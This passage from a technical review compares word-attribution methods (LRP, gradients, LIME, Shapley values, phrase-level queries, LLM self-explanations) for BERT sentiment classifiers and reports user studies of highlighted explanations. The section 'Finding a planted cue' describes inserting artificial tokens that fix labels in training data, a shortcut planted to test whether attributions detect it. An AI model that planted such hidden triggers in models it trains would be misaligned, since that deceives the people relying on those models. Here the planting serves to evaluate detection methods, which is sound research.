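The scores were fairly stable, but less so for long reviews. Both versions presumably started from the same pretrained BERT, which may explain some of the agreement. Wu and Ong also compared the scores of words that appear in all four datasets and found strong correlations between datasets for every method. They conclude that attribution methods generalise well across tasks with similar meanings, and that what BERT learns may generalise too.

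A method can consistently highlight the same words without identifying the ones the classifier relies on. When Wu and Ong deleted the highest-scoring words, accuracy fell by similar amounts for LRP and the two gradient methods, but attention tracing did little better than random deletion, even though its scores were consistent across retrained models and across datasets.

These results also provide little evidence about CP-LRP, which was developed later. Wu and Ong used an older form of LRP that approximated attention with a Taylor expansion around zero. They also discarded the signs of the scores, so the ranking shows which words mattered but not which sentiment they supported. In the treebank reviews, for example, LRP's five highest-scoring words included both "repetitive" and "hilarious".

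### Finding a planted cue

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether word scores can find a cue that is known to determine the label. They copied some reviews from a dataset, inserted artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, and set the copies' labels according to these tokens. They added the altered copies to the original training data, making it 20% larger.

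The cues came in three forms. In the simplest, one token meant positive and another meant negative. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. For the second and third forms, the researchers also inserted single tokens into some of the original reviews without changing the labels, so that no single token predicted the label.

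Classifiers trained on the mixed data were almost 100% accurate on new reviews containing the cues, while classifiers trained only on the original data were right half the time. The first group must have learned to use the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of these tokens appeared among each method's highest-ranked tokens, counting only the top one for the simplest cue and the top two for the others. The table shows the results for BERT.

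| Method | SST-2, one token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, order | IMDB, one token | IMDB, token in context | IMDB, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

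The simplest method worked best on BERT, but not on an LSTM, where Gradient×Input found the one-token cue every time and the size of the gradient found only about half of the tokens in the two-token cues. A developer can't assume that a method that finds cues in one model will find them in another. On BERT, averaging the coordinates of each token's gradient instead of measuring the gradient's overall size reduced the share of cue tokens found to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment on a single trained model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

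The comparison did not include LRP. Gradient×Input's poor results on BERT may not apply to CP-LRP, which treats attention and normalisation differently. Testing CP-LRP and AttnLRP on planted cues would be useful.

The planted cues were also much stronger than most real biases, because they always determined the label. A name that only slightly shifts the sentiment would be harder to find. In one SST-2 example, gradient magnitude ranked "eastwood" highest of all tokens, Gradient×Input and LIME ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients ranked it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could find evidence for or against that suspicion in these scores.

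### Why word scores can't show that "not" reverses "good"

Even a perfect score in the third experiment would reveal only part of the rule. A heat map can show that both tokens matter, but not that their order determines the label. Negation creates a similar problem, because the effect of "not" depends on the word it modifies.

Two classifiers can both give "not good" a score of −2 and an empty text a score of 0, even if one treats "good" as positive and reverses it after "not", while the other ignores "good" and treats "not" as negative.

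| | Reverses "good" | Treats "not" as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "good" | 2 | 0 |
| Score of "not" | 0 | −2 |
| Score of "not good" | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value of "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −2 | −2 |

The Shapley values are the same for both classifiers, so they cannot show which one handles negation. The difference matters because the second would also label "not bad" as negative. Any method that gives one score per word has the same limit, because two scores can't describe three separate effects, one for each word alone and one for the pair.

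Comparing relevance scores across sentences can reveal patterns that the scores for a single review can't. In the LSTM heat maps, for example, the relevance of "not" changed sign depending on the next word, which suggested that the network had learned something about negation.

### Scoring combinations of words

Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, address this limit by giving relevance to combinations of words. They divide the classifier's score into a term $\mu_L$ for every set $L$ of words in the text:

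$$f(x)=\sum_L\mu_L$$

One way to calculate the terms is to run the classifier on parts of the text. If an empty text scores zero, the term for a single word is the score of that word alone. The term for a pair is what remains after subtracting the scores of its two words:

$$\mu_{\{i,j\}}=f(x_{\{i,j\}})-f(x_{\{i\}})-f(x_{\{j\}})$$

The pair's term is −2 − 0 − 2 = −4 for the classifier that reverses "good" and −2 − (−2) − 0 = 0 for the other. The term distinguishes the two classifiers, although their word scores are the same.

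The relevance of a logical statement is the sum of the terms for the sets in which the statement is true. In the first classifier, "good without not" has a relevance of 2, "not without good" has 0, and "not and good" has −4, which add up to the score of −2. Schnake and colleagues call such statements queries, and a user can choose the query that fits their question.

The other way to calculate the terms extends LRP. It follows each path that relevance takes from token to token through the layers, rather than adding up all the relevance that reaches a word. The term for "not" and "good" is the total relevance of the paths that pass through both words and no others. With this method, the whole sentence stays in the input, so the term for "good" is not the score the classifier would give to "good" alone.

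Schnake and colleagues applied the method to a BERT sentiment classifier. In "That was not bad", which has positive sentiment, ordinary LRP gave high relevance to both "not" and "bad". The method gave high relevance to the two words in combination, but little to either word without the other. In "not very good", the largest terms belonged to "not" and "good" together and to all three words together. These scores are better evidence that the classifier combined the words than high scores for the individual words would be.

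The number of terms doubles with each additional word, so a 20-word sentence has more than a million. When Schnake and colleagues searched for the query that best matched a classifier's terms, they considered only sets of up to four words. They tried this search on sentences with two contrasting parts joined by "but", such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so." For this sentence, the best query was the presence of "delightfully" and the absence of "strange it is". Across 36 sentences, 83.9% of the best queries required words from the second part, and 93.5% excluded words from the first.

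This suggested that the classifier mostly relied on the second part of each sentence, so the researchers removed the rest. On 410 sentences, accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%, a net difference of one sentence. The second part always had the same sentiment as the correct label, so a good classifier should do well on it alone. The similar accuracy on full sentences suggests that the opposing first part rarely changed the overall result.

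The queries also did better than LRP in removal tests on BERT. When the aim was to lower the classifier's score as quickly as possible, the average score during removal on SST was −0.39 for the new method and 0.14 for LRP. On longer film reviews, the averages were −5.42 for the new method and −4.78 for LRP. However, the new method chose each word by estimating the output after removing it along with the words already removed, whereas LRP ranked all the words once at the start. This difference gave the new method an advantage in the comparison, though it also shows the benefit of considering words together.

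A simpler alternative is to score whole phrases. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Thogesan et al., 2025) does this with SHAP at different layers of BERT, though its evidence is mainly interpretations of a few example sentences.

### Explanations from large language models

A generative model can also name the words that support its answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's explanations of sentiment predictions were about as faithful as those of traditional attribution methods, but the two differed greatly.

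*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared models' self-explanations with LRP on newer models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. All four models classified almost every SST sentence correctly. On the English sentences, the words the models named agreed moderately in most cases with those people had marked. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell.

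LRP found important tokens more reliably than Gradient×Input, but the models' own explanations were better at finding the first few. This advantage came partly from the test, because Brandl and Eberle masked the words a model had named and ranked them by the measured effect, while LRP had to rank tokens without such trials. Masking the named words in random order had a smaller effect.

LRP and Gradient×Input often gave the most relevance to structural tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of the text. Brandl and Eberle note that the models need these tokens for their internal processing. The scores may therefore be faithful, but they do little to show which words in a review expressed the sentiment.

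### Do highlighted words help people?

Highlighted words might help people notice when a classifier is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with beer and book reviews. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative. Some worked alone, some saw a classifier's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted words. The classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

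For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 89% when they saw the classifier's prediction and confidence, and was not significantly different, at 88%, when they also saw highlights for the predicted class. The highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, people who saw highlights did about 5% better on the classifier's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easier to spot, so people learned to rely less on the classifier.

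The highlights came from LIME, so LRP might have selected different words. But more convincing highlights probably wouldn't have been enough to improve accuracy, because phrases that one of the researchers chose by hand to be convincing, shown to another group, did not significantly improve it either.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and estimated that the various explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. They argue that this was predictable because an explanation is computed from the review and the prediction, so it can't give new information to someone who already understands both perfectly. It can help only by drawing attention to something the reader missed, and most people miss little when they judge the sentiment of a short review.

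The evidence from other tasks is mixed, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also notes. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall. But they also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, a task that people do badly without help. LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random highlights raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words LIME selected.
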